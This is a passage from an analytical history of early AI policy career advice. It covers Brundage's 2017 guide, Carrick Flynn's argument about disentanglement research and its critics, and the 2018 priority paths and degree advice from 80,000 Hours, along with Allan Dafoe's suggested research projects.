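He told Wiblin that an AAAS fellow with a background in AI would probably go to an organisation that dealt with AI. He had heard that the fellowships were a good way to build career capital and learn how the political system works, but he warned that they would not necessarily put people in the right place to solve AI policy problems over the next few months.

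British readers could assist a member of parliament or join the civil service, for instance through its Fast Stream for graduates. Brundage also mentioned political campaigns, which teach skills such as speech writing and coalition building. He included strategy jobs at large technology companies too, even if they did not involve AI at first.

This advice was partly a response to the shortage of jobs. Wiblin said he quite often met very able people who wanted to work on AI policy but could find few groups that were hiring. Brundage answered that they should "cast a wide net" and include neighbouring fields. He mentioned the institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, university posts on AI and policy, and general policy jobs at technology companies. He expected jobs in AI companies to become somewhat less competitive as teams grew. He also said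 that worries about a lack of jobs had deterred some graduate students from AI safety a few years before prospects there improved. When Wiblin asked which vacancy he most wanted to see filled, Brundage named a policy researcher job at DeepMind.

### Networking

Brundage told readers to write to people in the field about their work and to join online groups. Much of the analysis was still unpublished, and some of it existed only in documents that researchers shared with each other. He told Wiblin that anyone who could pay for the trip and the ticket could attend the big AI conferences, and he recommended their workshops on policy and law. Many people also visited the Future of Humanity Institute just to learn about its work.

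Some evidence suggests that contacts mattered. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* reports that 90% of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's work tests had heard about the job from several sources in its existing networks. None had come through its outreach to strangers. Contacts may not fully explain this, since people already in the network were more likely to know the ideas, and Muehlhauser thought one of the tests might have given too much weight to that familiarity. Either way, an outsider who applied without contacts was probably at a disadvantage.

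### From AI to policy, and from policy to AI

Brundage described two typical ways for people with careers elsewhere to enter the field. AI researchers could become AI policy researchers or practitioners, and people who worked on other kinds of policy could specialise in AI.

He advised the AI researchers to immerse themselves in politics and policy, and to look over the whole range of issues before choosing one. They could also find a collaborator or a team with policy expertise, so that they could contribute while they learned. People coming from policy needed a solid technical foundation, and he suggested online courses, university classes or even a master's degree in AI. He also recommended conferences such as We Robot, where they could see how AI differed from the issues they already knew.

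Brundage called the move from AI to policy "particularly exciting" for two reasons. Few people with strong technical backgrounds worked in policy, so each additional one was especially valuable. He also thought such a person could sometimes influence AI more by developing and promoting solutions for a whole organisation or country than by working on separate technical projects.

The first reason is convincing but incomplete. 80,000 Hours was also urging people with the same skills to do technical safety research, and that field would lose anyone who switched to policy. Brundage gave no example of a researcher who had achieved more by moving into policy, so the second reason was a hope, though a reasonable one when hardly anyone had tried.

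Wiblin had met people who preferred policy because they thought their mathematics was too weak for technical work. Brundage told him that policy was different from technical research but no easier or harder, and that it would always involve relationships and qualitative analysis. He thought the main challenge for newcomers from either field was to improve where they were weak rather than rely on what they already knew.

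### Two tests of fit

The guide has two tests for readers who are unsure whether the work would suit them. In the first, Brundage suggests trying a few items from the reading list, which ranges from the 2016 White House report to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two AI textbooks. He calls it "probably a bad sign" if they are all boring, and says readers who find the subject important, or notice gaps they could fill, should be encouraged.

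This test takes very little effort and probably deters people who would dislike research. It is a poorer guide for practitioners, who spend much of their time consulting and negotiating. Brundage warned that the more demanding items mattered more for research than for the other roles. In 2024 he added another possible explanation for boredom, that the person's work is too generic.

The second test came from Beckstead. He thought it reasonable for smart, very self-directed people with a strong interest in AI strategy to spend 50 to 500 hours finding out whether they could make progress on its questions alone. He wanted work on the safe release of powerful systems, and on the most plausible ways transformative AI might arrive and how governments, companies and researchers could respond. He also wanted a good set of milestones for tracking progress, with the probability of reaching each within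 five, ten and fifteen years. People taking the test would write a paper that either gave a helpful overview of one question or explained a small part of it particularly well. He advised them to talk to as many serious thinkers on the subject as possible.

At 40 hours a week, 50 hours is little more than a week's work and 500 hours is about three months. Experience at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead's employer, suggests that 50 hours is too few. Muehlhauser describes how it put applicants through a résumé screen, three work tests and an interview before inviting some to a three-month paid trial. In most cases, staff did not have a good idea of who suited the job until about two months into the trial, or roughly 350 hours of work. Muehlhauser doubted that they could find out much sooner than four to six weeks in.

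The comparison is imperfect because the analysts did more varied work, including an evaluation of grants for farm animal welfare. But AI strategy in 2017 shared their main difficulty, which was that much of the work was new, so nobody could show applicants what a good finished piece looked like. A person working alone has the same problem and no employer to assess the results.

People therefore learn more from passing Beckstead's test than from failing it. Someone who writes a paper that experts find useful has demonstrated ability and can show the paper to employers. Brundage wrote in 2024 that written output counts for a lot in hiring and that no formal credential could assure him a person would add value. Someone who produces nothing useful may lack the ability, or may have chosen too hard a question or need colleagues and a supervisor. After 50 hours, most people could learn only whether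 they enjoy the work enough to continue.

### Who could afford it

A student with a free summer or an employee with savings could do 500 hours of unpaid work, but someone with a full-time job would need almost two years at five hours a week. Beckstead recommended applying to EA Grants, a programme that the Centre for Effective Altruism launched in the same month as the guide. The Centre's *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* lists grants of up to £100,000 per person, from a total of £500,000 for 2017.

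According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, the first round of the programme, which no longer exists, drew 722 applications for projects of all kinds. The centre funded 22 of them, about 3%, with an average of roughly £17,000 each, and passed another 11 to Open Philanthropy. Its staff estimated that about a quarter of the funded projects would not have happened without a grant. The other grantees would have had less time for their projects, because they would have looked for money elsewhere, taken paid work or gone into debt. Many of the most promising applicants were already deeply involved in effective altruism, so the grants were harder to get for newcomers, who had the most reason to test themselves.

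Paid fellowships are now the nearest equivalent. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered £12,000 for three months in London. Three months of full-time work is about 480 hours, close to the top of Beckstead's range. GovAI set no strict degree requirement, but it selected for relevant expertise and good judgement about research, so applicants already needed some evidence of ability. Its Washington fellowship that summer paid $21,000 and was open only to people with the right to work in the United States.

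## September 2017: Flynn's argument that most people should prepare and wait

Beckstead's suggestion that people test themselves on AI strategy questions took up only part of an appendix to Brundage's guide. Three months later, Flynn put those questions at the centre of his advice. He argued that the field could not use most of the people who wanted to join it until a few unusually able researchers had made its main questions clearer. In the meantime, he thought everyone else should build skills and gain influence.

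Flynn had come to the Future of Humanity Institute about two years earlier, flying from the United States at four days' notice to be its office manager on a three-week contract. As the institute's main recruiter, he saw how able the applicants were and how few of them it could use. He wrote the post as a private member of the effective altruism community, called it his best guess and said he would not be surprised if his views changed. Twelve people commented on his drafts, and he described several of their disagreements in endnotes, which include some of the best criticism of the post.

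### Four kinds of work

Flynn divided the field into four categories, which he called tentative and told readers to feel free to discard afterwards:

- AI strategy research covers much the same questions as in Brundage's guide, including their political, economic, military and ethical sides.
- AI policy implementation is the practical work of making the transition to advanced AI safe, in government, politics, companies and non-profits. It includes lobbying, communications and deciding where money goes.
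- Operations means building, managing and staffing the organisations that do the research and the policy work.
- Disentanglement research is work on questions so new that nobody has settled the basic concepts, the methods or even what exactly to ask.

Disentanglement is a way of working that researchers could use in any subject, including AI strategy or welfare economics. Flynn compared it to quantitative research. He thought AI strategy needed a great deal of disentanglement because the subject was so young.

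Jade Leung, one of Flynn's reviewers, noticed that his categories left out policy research, which compares ways to carry out a strategy before anyone tries them. For example, if strategists conclude that the leading AI developers should accept inspections, someone still has to work out whether a treaty, a licence or a subsidy would be most likely to get them to agree. Brundage expected policy researchers to spend much of their time on such questions, so readers of his guide would not have found their job among Flynn's four categories. Flynn agreed that the gap was important and quoted her comment, but he did not change the categories.

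In another endnote, Flynn quoted a draft by Allan Dafoe, the political scientist whom Beckstead had recommended as a doctoral supervisor. The draft divided AI strategy into four clusters of research, a scheme that does have room for such work. Dafoe explained the clusters by comparing them to building a new city, and he expected most work in one cluster to draw on the others. The table's last column pairs each cluster with a question that Flynn raised elsewhere in the post.

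| Dafoe's cluster | What it would cover in building a city | A matching question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | Inputs and constraints, such as the price and strength of steel | How is the technology likely to develop? |
| AI politics | The competing motives of developers, residents and businesses, the harm they might do one another and how they could cooperate | What drives an arms race, and what could slow one? |
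| AI governance | The infrastructure, laws and norms of the best possible city, and master plans that people could agree on | What institutions should govern advanced AI? |
| AI policy | The actual policies for building it | Should developers be strictly liable for AI accidents? |

Dafoe treated policy design as part of AI strategy, whereas Flynn's definitions left it between strategy and implementation. "AI policy" is much narrower here than in Brundage's guide, where it covered all societal decision-making about AI. Dafoe published a full research agenda in 2018.

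### Questions too tangled to study

Flynn began by arguing that a good strategy for advanced AI depended on answers to enormous, overlapping and poorly defined questions that lay outside most established fields. These included whether one power or several would dominate, how openly researchers should publish, and how rival countries could come to trust each other. He added that researchers also had to look for further questions, in case they had missed one that would change their overall view.

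Flynn expected progress to come in stages. Disentanglement would turn a vague worry into questions that an economist or a lawyer could study, their answers would suggest a strategic direction, and that direction would lead to concrete policies that people in government and industry could carry out. He thought this had already begun, because researchable questions had appeared as Nick Bostrom and others sketched out the subject. Even a little progress on disentanglement could therefore create work for dozens or hundreds of other people. He compared them to the framers of a house, who cannot start until the foundation is finished.

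Ben Garfinkel, the Yale graduate whom 80,000 Hours had advised in person, supplied an example for the endnotes. He asked which scenarios for AI development are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily and piece by piece, as technology did during the industrial revolution, or sudden breakthroughs might take it from roughly its 2017 level to systems better than humans at nearly everything. He thought the most likely course would not look much like either.

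Garfinkel wanted a good taxonomy of scenarios so that people could say, for instance, that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. A crude version is easy to make. The table compares strict liability, a policy whose merits Flynn considered unclear, with funding safety research, which he thought safe to recommend. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care.

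| Scenario | Strict liability for AI accidents | Funding for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| A. Steady, piecemeal improvement | Helps, because small accidents come first and developers who pay for them have a reason to take more care | Helps, because researchers can try their methods on each new generation of systems |
| B. Steady improvement, then a rapid advance | Helps if courts and insurers set good standards before the rapid phase | Helps, especially before the rapid phase |
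| C. A sudden jump from present-level systems | Helps little, because the first serious accident may be too large for anyone to compensate | Helps if the research comes before the jump |

A "robust" policy, in Flynn's sense, helps in every row. Strict liability might be a good idea, but a government would need to know which row it was in. Funding safety research is worth doing in all three rows.

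The hard part is defining the rows. Scenario B covers everything between the extremes, and Garfinkel thought the truth probably lay there. Dividing it properly would mean deciding what "rapid" refers to (scientific progress, economic growth or one developer's lead over the others) and how these are related. Garfinkel said that important terms such as "AGI" and "recursive self-improvement" were too vague for this. He thought that even the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated at length whether progress would be sudden, had found it difficult to explain to each other exactly what they believed.

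Leung described what useful disentanglement research might look like when finished. It could be a model of one part of AI strategy, showing its components, the outside factors that affect it and the links between them. It could analyse the pressures on a few actors, such as two laboratories that each fear the other will release a system first. Or it could break down one possible future into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every case. The table above is a very small attempt at the last kind.

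A commenter with experience of the medical establishment objected to this method. If ten smart effective altruists wrote such a set of hypotheses about medicine, the commenter thought, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that an experienced insider could disprove in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, which are just as complex, so people might learn more by working inside these institutions, even on less important issues, than by theorising about them. This is a good objection to strategy research on how institutions behave, but it applies less to Garfinkel's question, because in 2017 nobody had inside experience of a transition to advanced AI.

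Flynn reported that none of his reviewers clearly rejected his description of disentanglement research, but some questioned whether it was so central. They disagreed about how many well-defined questions were left to answer and how far the answers would clarify strategy. One also thought that his list of tangled questions was a poor sample of the important ones. Brundage's guide had listed several questions that specialists could start on without waiting, including whether AI would make it cheap to find security vulnerabilities and what might follow if AI systems could write text designed to persuade particular groups. So there was probably more for ordinary specialists to do in 2017 than Flynn implied, although their answers alone would not have shown which strategy to adopt.

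### A rare skill that was hard to spot

Flynn had tried disentanglement research and failed, and he had watched "much smarter and more capable people" struggle with it too. He came to think of it as a separate aptitude, like one for mathematics or languages, that people with other talents might lack. He could recognise good work once someone had finished it, but he could not produce it himself. He thought the only useful sign that a person would be good at it was that they had already done it well.

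That made recruitment very difficult. Few people did this work full time, and employers could not find more just by looking for good degrees. Flynn asked anyone with a record of success to get in touch, even if they did not want to leave their current job or work at his institute. He advised those who were unsure to read around the subject, choose a difficult question, try to answer it and send in the result if it went well. He admitted that his best advice on the method was to "do magic".

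Flynn's evidence came from recruiting in a very small field. It shows that good researchers of this kind were scarce, but it is much weaker support for the idea that the skill is a fixed aptitude, because few people had practised it for long or had anyone to teach them. One commenter thought the skill would improve with practice like any other, and that the field needed places where people could practise together.

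Another commenter thought the solution might be simple. If good work is easy to recognise, Bostrom should be able to design a test for it. Applicants would write a page or two on a deliberately vague question, and most weak answers would be obvious within a paragraph or two. The commenter also complained that the post had made readers aware of the shortage while discouraging them from doing anything about it. Open Philanthropy's long trials of new analysts suggest that such a test would be too short to identify the best people, but it could still have given far more people a quick first attempt and some feedback, which few would get by working alone.

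Several readers found the concept of disentanglement research unclear. One had searched the websites of the Future of Humanity Institute and another research group for the word "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples of good work with a sentence or so on each. A second said the concept seemed to need clarifying, since all the examples were either about AI strategy or completely abstract. A third asked which existing discipline was closest to it.

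Flynn told the third reader that the closest discipline was very good analytic philosophy, with Bostrom again as the example. He said the work also resembled what mathematicians, theoretical physicists and people who build models often do. He also named the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, the economist Ronald Coase and, with a question mark, the physicist Richard Feynman. These examples are more helpful than a definition. Schelling, for instance, analysed nuclear threats as a kind of bargaining, which gave other scholars a problem they could work on. But all these people are famous for exceptional work, so a graduate student would still have had little idea what a modest success looked like.

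One commenter suggested that the movement itself might be part of the difficulty. The commenter thought that finding new questions takes a relaxed and playful state of mind, but that effective altruists approached AI strategy with obligation and urgency and were intimidated by prestigious figures such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The commenter proposed having people develop their own views separately and bringing together small groups of outside experts with "beer and whiteboards", but admitted not having studied the research on creativity. Still, the suggestion raises a possibility the post passes over, that the scarce people might be working in other fields and have no connection with effective altruism.

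The term stayed in use after these complaints. The EA Forum wiki entry *Disentanglement research* credits Flynn with coining it and lists later posts on AI, nuclear risk, biosecurity and institutional decision-making, the most recent from 2025. This range fits his view that the method is not specific to any one subject.

### Why most policy had to wait

Flynn thought people should not promote concrete policies without answers to the strategic questions, and he reported that his community widely agreed. It was unclear whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, whether they should set up a national AI laboratory or spend more on AI research, and how they should regulate autonomous weapons. Mistakes might be hard to correct, because people who have just lobbied for a law would find it difficult to get the opposite law passed, and because an arms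 race is much easier to start than to stop.

He also distrusted the usual political rules of thumb. Thoughtful people had tentatively suggested to him that openness, competition law and government regulation might be harmful in this area, and that more surveillance or corporate concentration might be good. He found this very counter-intuitive but could not dismiss it. He concluded that people should wait until the overall picture was clear and then push for whatever would lead to the best outcome.

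There were a few exceptions. Flynn considered three recommendations to governments safe in spite of the uncertainty, and added a tentative fourth:

1. Fund safety research.
2. Commit to a common good principle, meaning that advanced AI should be developed for the benefit of all humanity.
3. Avoid arms races.
4. Perhaps fund joint research projects between governments, in countries that are fairly neutral politically, with open membership and a strong commitment to the common good.

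Of the four recommendations, only the one on safety research and the tentative fourth are things a government could fund directly. The other two are aims that leave the means open, as Brundage pointed out in a comment that Flynn quoted. Brundage wrote that arms races are probably bad, but that there are many conceivable ways to avoid them and nobody knew which was best. He worried that a big new international project might create opportunities for leaks and make AI more political. Governments could instead offer money or computing hardware to existing developers that opened themselves to inspection, an idea similar to the monitoring agreement he had described to Wiblin in June. He did not endorse either option, and another reviewer warned Flynn that his short list of recommendations might be controversial.

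The most detailed reply came from a commenter who claimed an inside view of policymaking and agreed with most of the post. The commenter doubted that the uncertainty would ever go away, because many questions in AI strategy are "wicked problems", the policy term for problems too complex and disputed to have a definitive solution. Meanwhile, other people would act. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, Washington think tanks were hiring, and policymakers had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks that month on AI's strategic importance. If the people most concerned about safety stayed silent, governments would still make policy, but with less thought, and those who had taken part from the start would have the influence.

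The commenter listed some benefits of moving early. Whoever introduces policymakers to AI can present it as a safety issue before policymakers come to see it as a source of military advantage. Publishing a proposal early gives critics time to improve it before anyone adopts it. Reversible mistakes are better made early, when they do less harm, although it is often unclear in advance which mistakes are reversible.

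Flynn's premise that early moves are hard to undo supports this commenter as much as it supports him, because a bad law that someone else writes is also hard to repeal. Waiting is the better choice only if the policies that people in the field might promote too early would do more damage than the ones that others would pass without them. Flynn did not make that comparison or reply to the comment. His caution is more convincing for proposals that could themselves turn out to be harmful, such as a national AI laboratory, than for smaller and more reversible steps.

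A second commenter pressed the point about timing, arguing that in some policy areas the opportunity to act might last only one to five years, so people could not wait for disentanglement, which might never finish. The commenter thought that foreseeing everything that could go wrong with a policy was about as hard as doing the same for the design of an AI system. It might be better to "start iterating and create feedback loops", since governments are more likely to get a chance to correct a bad policy than developers are to correct a badly designed advanced AI.

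### What everyone else should do

Flynn concluded from this that a large majority of interested people, including extremely talented ones, would find it difficult to contribute directly in the near term. He worried that they would feel rejected, and told them that their expected value to the cause was very high even if nobody could employ them yet.

Flynn had no particular expectation of how long the wait would last. If strategic answers came slowly and AI came quickly, there might be very little time to mobilise a large number of people. It takes years to become a senior official or a trusted adviser, so people had to start before they knew what they would be asking for. This was his answer to a question Brundage's guide had left open, which was what happens if AI advances suddenly while future practitioners are still junior.

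Flynn sent readers to Brundage's guide for details on how to prepare. He recommended graduate school, relevant internships and degrees in policy, politics and international relations, the quantitative social sciences or law. He especially favoured positions of influence in government, above all the US federal government, even where the chance of reaching them was small. The reasoning is that if a senior post gives someone a hundred times the influence of an ordinary job, a one-in-fifty chance of getting it gives twice as much influence on average as the ordinary job for certain. This reasoning suits a movement that sends many people down the same path, though 49 in 50 of them will not reach the post. Other options included grantmaking, lobbying, advising technology companies and electoral politics, and Flynn himself ran for Congress in 2022.

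He also wanted people to stay in touch with effective altruism through its meetings, conferences and newsletters, so that AI strategy and policy would become a "strong self-reinforcing career network". The plan depended on this because someone who joins the civil service at 25 to help at 35 may lose interest in the meantime, and nobody can mobilise people they have lost contact with. The drawback is that members of such a network mostly hear from people who already agree with them.

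Another commenter thought that preparation needed more substance. People in politics were already preparing for narrow AI, meaning systems that do particular tasks, because of predictions that it would eliminate 30% or more of jobs within twenty years. They were not thinking about general AI, which they assumed was further off. The commenter argued that responding well to narrow AI would matter a great deal in itself, since mass unemployment could destabilise countries. People who worked on it would also build reputations, and if they kept in contact with the researchers doing disentanglement, they could make recommendations about general AI when these were needed.

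Working on near-term issues is more practical than waiting for a signal, and close to Brundage's view that such work is a useful step for many people. Flynn's plan is also awkward because people gain influence in government by working on the issues of the day. An adviser who declined to take a position on driverless cars or autonomous weapons until the strategic picture was clear would probably not advance far. It is uncertain whether experience with near-term issues would carry over to long-term ones. Garfinkel listed the connection between the two as another question that still needed disentangling.

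### Whom the field wanted straight away

Besides people who could do disentanglement research, Flynn wanted specialists who could help to advance strategy research immediately. He named six areas of expertise:

- Mandarin, Chinese politics or China's machine learning community
- International relations, including international law, the design of institutions, grand strategy and the history of transformative technologies
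- High-level experience in policy, diplomacy or defence
- Forecasting, of technology and other things
- Quantitative social science, such as economics or the analysis of surveys
- Law or policy

Flynn expected people in these fields to help with topics such as arms races, diplomatic coordination and how soon particular capabilities might arrive. He encouraged even those who were only moderately strong in these areas to get in touch, because they might be underrating themselves. Taken literally, his list covers a large share of the graduates who would have read the post, so his claim that most people had to wait rested partly on how few researchers the institutes could take on.

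Flynn thought the shortage of managers and administrators was a smaller problem than the shortage of disentanglement research, but that it made the research shortage worse, since it is hard to build a research group without people to run it. His institute alone had four operations jobs to fill in the next few months, some senior and some junior, and it needed a temporary junior person at once. Other organisations had similar gaps. A shortage of institutions might also delay the later mobilisation. One reviewer described a circular problem, in which strategy work needed new institutions to house it, but people could not know which ones to build until they had answered more of the basic questions.

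Flynn recommended the senior operations jobs to experienced managers, and the junior ones to recent graduates who had organised projects or groups and wanted a few years to find their direction. They would learn the subject from the people around them and make useful contacts, as he had. One reviewer warned against encouraging highly qualified people to take junior operations jobs expecting to move straight into research, because this could create awkwardness and an unhealthy culture. Flynn thought this was probably right and advised readers not to treat the jobs as a way into research. He also called operations an extremely valuable career in its own right.

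A commenter asked what an operations job involved and why the vacancies were still open. Flynn did not reply at the time, but what he wrote as carrickflynn when the institute closed in 2024 gives part of the answer. He recalled that he had once exchanged 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and that a colleague, Tanya Singh, had at times worked 21 or 22 hours a day. He credited the operations staff with keeping the institute alive long enough for its work to spread to dozens of other organisations, but wrote that their sacrifices had damaged their health, family lives and sometimes careers, and that he did not want others to do the same. Flynn was praising former colleagues, and Oxford's bureaucracy may have been unusually slow. His account still supports the claim that operations work was essential and overlooked,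 but it weakens the case for a junior operations job as a pleasant way to spend a few years deciding what to do next.

### "No longer endorsed"

Flynn gave no date or reason for the label that now heads the forum version of his post, and none of his eight comments on the forum mentions it. About three years after the post came out, a reader asked him to reassess the state of disentanglement research and the chances of finding work in the field, but he did not reply. The label applies to the whole post, so it is not evidence that he rejected any particular claim.

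### What changed from the 2017 guide

Brundage and Flynn both prioritized research over implementing policy. Brundage did so mainly because he thought an extra person would do the most good there at the time, and he saw useful practical work to do on short-term issues in the meantime. Flynn argued that most implementation depended on strategy research, apart from a few safe recommendations, and he did not treat short-term policy as a separate category.

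Flynn's advice to job seekers was more selective than Brundage's, which had been to cast a wide net. Flynn still wanted them to build careers in government and industry, but he was blunter about their prospects of contributing soon and more specific about who was in short supply. He listed six areas of expertise, starting with knowledge of China, which Brundage had not listed as a discipline. He did not include knowledge of AI, the first subject on Brundage's list, apart from familiarity with machine learning in China.

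Flynn also added operations, which was not one of Brundage's four roles. This gave recent graduates at least one kind of job they could apply for immediately. Policy research, which Brundage had described most fully, fit least clearly into Flynn's scheme.

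## 2018: AI policy and strategy listed first among ten priority paths

Flynn wrote for people already interested in AI. On 12 August 2018, 80,000 Hours published an article for people who might not have chosen a problem yet, and listed AI policy and strategy first among ten careers. In notes on its work that year, 80,000 Hours (2019) admitted that its views on which paths were best had not been clear before, and called the article probably its most important of 2018.

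### From problems to jobs in six steps

80,000 Hours began with a process for drawing up a short list of careers:

1. Choose the two to four global problems that seem most pressing.
2. Identify the main bottlenecks to progress on each.
3. Find careers that would relieve those bottlenecks.
4. Concentrate on the ones with the best personal fit.
5. Estimate the impact of the top options in numbers.
6. Narrow the options down, or start again if none is suitable.

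A person first chooses a problem by its scale, neglectedness and solvability. The second step, finding the problem's bottleneck, leads to particular jobs because it shows what kind of help the problem lacks. In its main annual review, 80,000 Hours (2019) said that a shortage of skills held back its priority problems more than a shortage of money did.

The fifth step is harder to follow, but 80,000 Hours made similar estimates when it scored the career changes it had influenced. It gave about 100 points to someone who moved into a promising position on a priority path, such as AI strategy research at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI. The scores were expected values, so someone with roughly a 10% chance of getting that far received about 10 points. 80,000 Hours put many entry-level policy jobs in this group. It had originally intended 100 points to equal $1 million to $10 million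 of good done, though it saw many problems with the conversion. A reader's own estimate would depend mostly on a guess about their chances.

80,000 Hours also named five broad categories of career, and expected almost every graduate to find a good option in at least one of them. The categories were research in relevant areas, government and policy work, jobs at effective non-profits, using an unusual strength where there was a need for it, and "otherwise" earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. AI policy and strategy belonged to the first two.

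### The ten paths and their order

80,000 Hours was especially enthusiastic about ten narrower paths, which it called extremely competitive but worth testing for anyone who might suit them:

1. AI policy and strategy
2. Technical research on AI safety
3. Grantmaking in the top problem areas
4. Work in effective altruist organisations
5. Operations management in organisations concerned with global catastrophic risks and effective altruism
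6. Global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most
7. Strategy and research on biological risks
8. Expertise on China
9. Earning to give in quantitative trading
10. Research on the psychology of decision-making, and its application

80,000 Hours numbered the paths but did not say that the numbers were a ranking. It probably put AI policy and strategy first deliberately, because in its advice on the path it shared Brundage's view that this work mattered as much as technical safety research and was more neglected. By its usual method, that makes an additional person more valuable in policy, provided that the two kinds of work are equally tractable. The rest of the order is less informative, since the examples of priority paths in the notes for 2018 listed global priorities research before operations, the reverse of their order in August. The fourth step also told readers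 to go by personal fit, so a good manager had no reason to prefer the first path to the fifth.

### Which parts of the AI policy advice date from 2018

80,000 Hours kept editing its advice on the AI policy path after August 2018. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (Todd, 2021) is a version of that advice with parts from several years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, posted it on the EA Forum on 9 November 2021.

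| Statement in the 2021 version | Probable date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only a handful of researchers work on long-term AI policy | 2018 | GovAI had five full-time researchers at the end of that year |
| Research is very hard to enter for anyone outside the top 30 or so | 2018 to 2020 | Todd described this as the situation "until recently" |
| Some leading organisations have begun to recruit junior and mid-career researchers | After 2018 | Todd contrasted this with the earlier situation |
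| Policy posts could absorb hundreds of people | Around January 2019 | The 2019 US guide had the same figure |
| Machine learning is the best degree for those who can get into a top school | Late 2018 or after | 80,000 Hours listed this route among the things it had learned in 2018 |
| The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, is a new think tank | 2019 | CSET opened that year |
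| GovAI is hiring | December 2021 | The sentence carries its own date |

The last entry is dated a month after the post, so even this copy includes later edits. People who read the article in August 2018 may not have seen the order of degrees or the claim about hundreds of posts, although 80,000 Hours was giving similar advice by January 2019.

### Research for a few, policy for hundreds

Todd organised the path around three aims: sharing the benefits of powerful AI widely, avoiding military competition over it, and getting its developers to cooperate on safety. People on the path would do research (developing strategy and policy proposals) or implementation, and the two overlapped. This definition of research covered the work that Jade Leung had found missing from Flynn's categories.

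Todd shortened Flynn's idea of disentanglement to one sentence. He left out Flynn's view that disentanglement took a rare aptitude, and described the lack of mentors and positions as a separate difficulty.

Positions were scarce. According to its annual report for 2018, GovAI had a core of five full-time researchers, produced more than ten pieces of research that year, and had many more applicants than it could take. The Future of Humanity Institute had just announced doctoral scholarships and a programme for research scholars, which would add some places. Todd's figure of about 30 is hard to reconcile with his remark that only a handful of people did this research, and he didn't explain it. The figure may have included students and part-time affiliates, or people expected to be hired soon.

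Todd suggested that people who could not get a research post should either keep building expertise until the field had developed, as Flynn advised, or concentrate on policy posts. In the 2019 US guide, 80,000 Hours explained the estimate of hundreds of such posts. Under its scoring system, 30 strategy researchers at 100 points each would be worth 3,000 points, the same as 300 people in entry-level policy jobs at 10 points each. The scores were crude, and 80,000 Hours reduced them when it thought a person would have made the same move anyway. But they suggest that it could have valued the two groups about equally while valuing each researcher far more than each junior official.

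The requirements differed too. Researchers would typically need to be able to get into a top-ten graduate school in a relevant subject, and Todd suggested they ask whether reading about the issues gave them new ideas. Government work called for sociable people with a range of skills and patience with bureaucracy, ideally US citizens with nothing in their past that might cause trouble in a sensitive post. Todd recommended either kind of work only to people convinced that long-term AI safety is important.

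In its notes for 2018, 80,000 Hours listed among its problems the demoralising effect of these high standards on readers who could not enter the priority paths. Bowerman gave specialist advice on AI policy to 46 people that year, about a fifth of everyone the organisation advised. He also surveyed 134 people about what kept them out of the field. Their main obstacle was a lack of information about concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and funding. These obstacles to individuals may not be what held back the field, but a better guide could provide the missing information.

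### An order of preference for degrees

Todd gave more definite advice on graduate study than Brundage did. His first choice was machine learning, for people who could get into a top-ten computer science school. Failing that, he recommended law at Yale or Harvard, international relations for those who wanted to do research, or strategic studies for those who preferred implementation.

Todd gave no reasons for this order. In the notes for 2018, studying machine learning and working in an AI laboratory was only something that "may be a good entry route", and in January 2019 80,000 Hours still mentioned law, policy, international relations and machine learning together without ranking them. A tentative suggestion had become the top recommendation, and there is no published evidence of how. One argument for it is that few people in policy had a technical background, as Brundage had pointed out.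 Another is that someone with a machine learning degree could also move into technical safety research. But a doctorate in a demanding subject takes years that a future official could spend in government, and Todd did not discuss this drawback.

The people whose successes 80,000 Hours reported for 2018 took other routes. Cullen, a law student at Harvard, had planned to earn to give in corporate law until an adviser suggested AI policy. Cullen was working part-time at GovAI and intended to join OpenAI as a policy researcher. Carina Prunkl, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics, joined the Future of Humanity Institute's scholars programme to work on AI ethics and governance. Caleb W, a former policy adviser in the New Zealand government, began a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, aiming to enter US policy. These are only three examples, selected by 80,000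 Hours, but Cullen and Caleb W fit the later advice on law and strategic studies quite well.

### Dafoe's questions for ordinary specialists

Flynn had left many specialists wondering what they could usefully study. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview published in May, was more encouraging. Dafoe, who now directed GovAI, agreed that disentanglement seemed the highest priority for research and was hard to do at scale. But he thought the field already had enough well-defined questions for "normal science", meaning routine research by people who agree on the problem and the methods. Since he spoke of the problems raised by "2017 AI", the conversation probably took place within a few months of Flynn's post. The two therefore differed more because of judgement than because of any progress made in 2018.

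Dafoe recommended modular projects, which a person can finish without first solving everything else, such as economic models of races between developers, forecasting, surveys of public opinion and the design of institutions. He also suggested historical case studies, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The report behind that plan had identified which steps in producing nuclear energy were dangerous in themselves, so that an international body could control only those. A historian could ask whether AI has any equivalent steps. Dafoe expected this to be harder for AI, because developers can often turn a system built for a harmless task to a harmful one.

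His advice on choosing a project differed from the process that 80,000 Hours published three months later. He told people to look for a part of the subject that matched their background and interests, and not to search for the single most valuable problem, since nobody knew which it was. He thought even people without the most useful training could retrain within a year. Students could find sympathetic supervisors by presenting transformative AI as an example of something their discipline already studied, such as dual-use technology or industrial policy. People could also specialise in a neighbouring subject like cybersecurity or unemployment and wait for AI to affect it.

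Dafoe's recommendation of such projects is in some tension with his other advice. He also warned social scientists against choosing questions to suit their methods, which he compared to looking for lost keys under a lamp-post because the light is better there. A modular project with a sympathetic supervisor is quite likely to be chosen for convenience in this way. He may have been right to recommend such projects anyway, because a beginner learns more from a finished case study than from an abandoned general theory, but they were no substitute for the disentanglement he considered most important.

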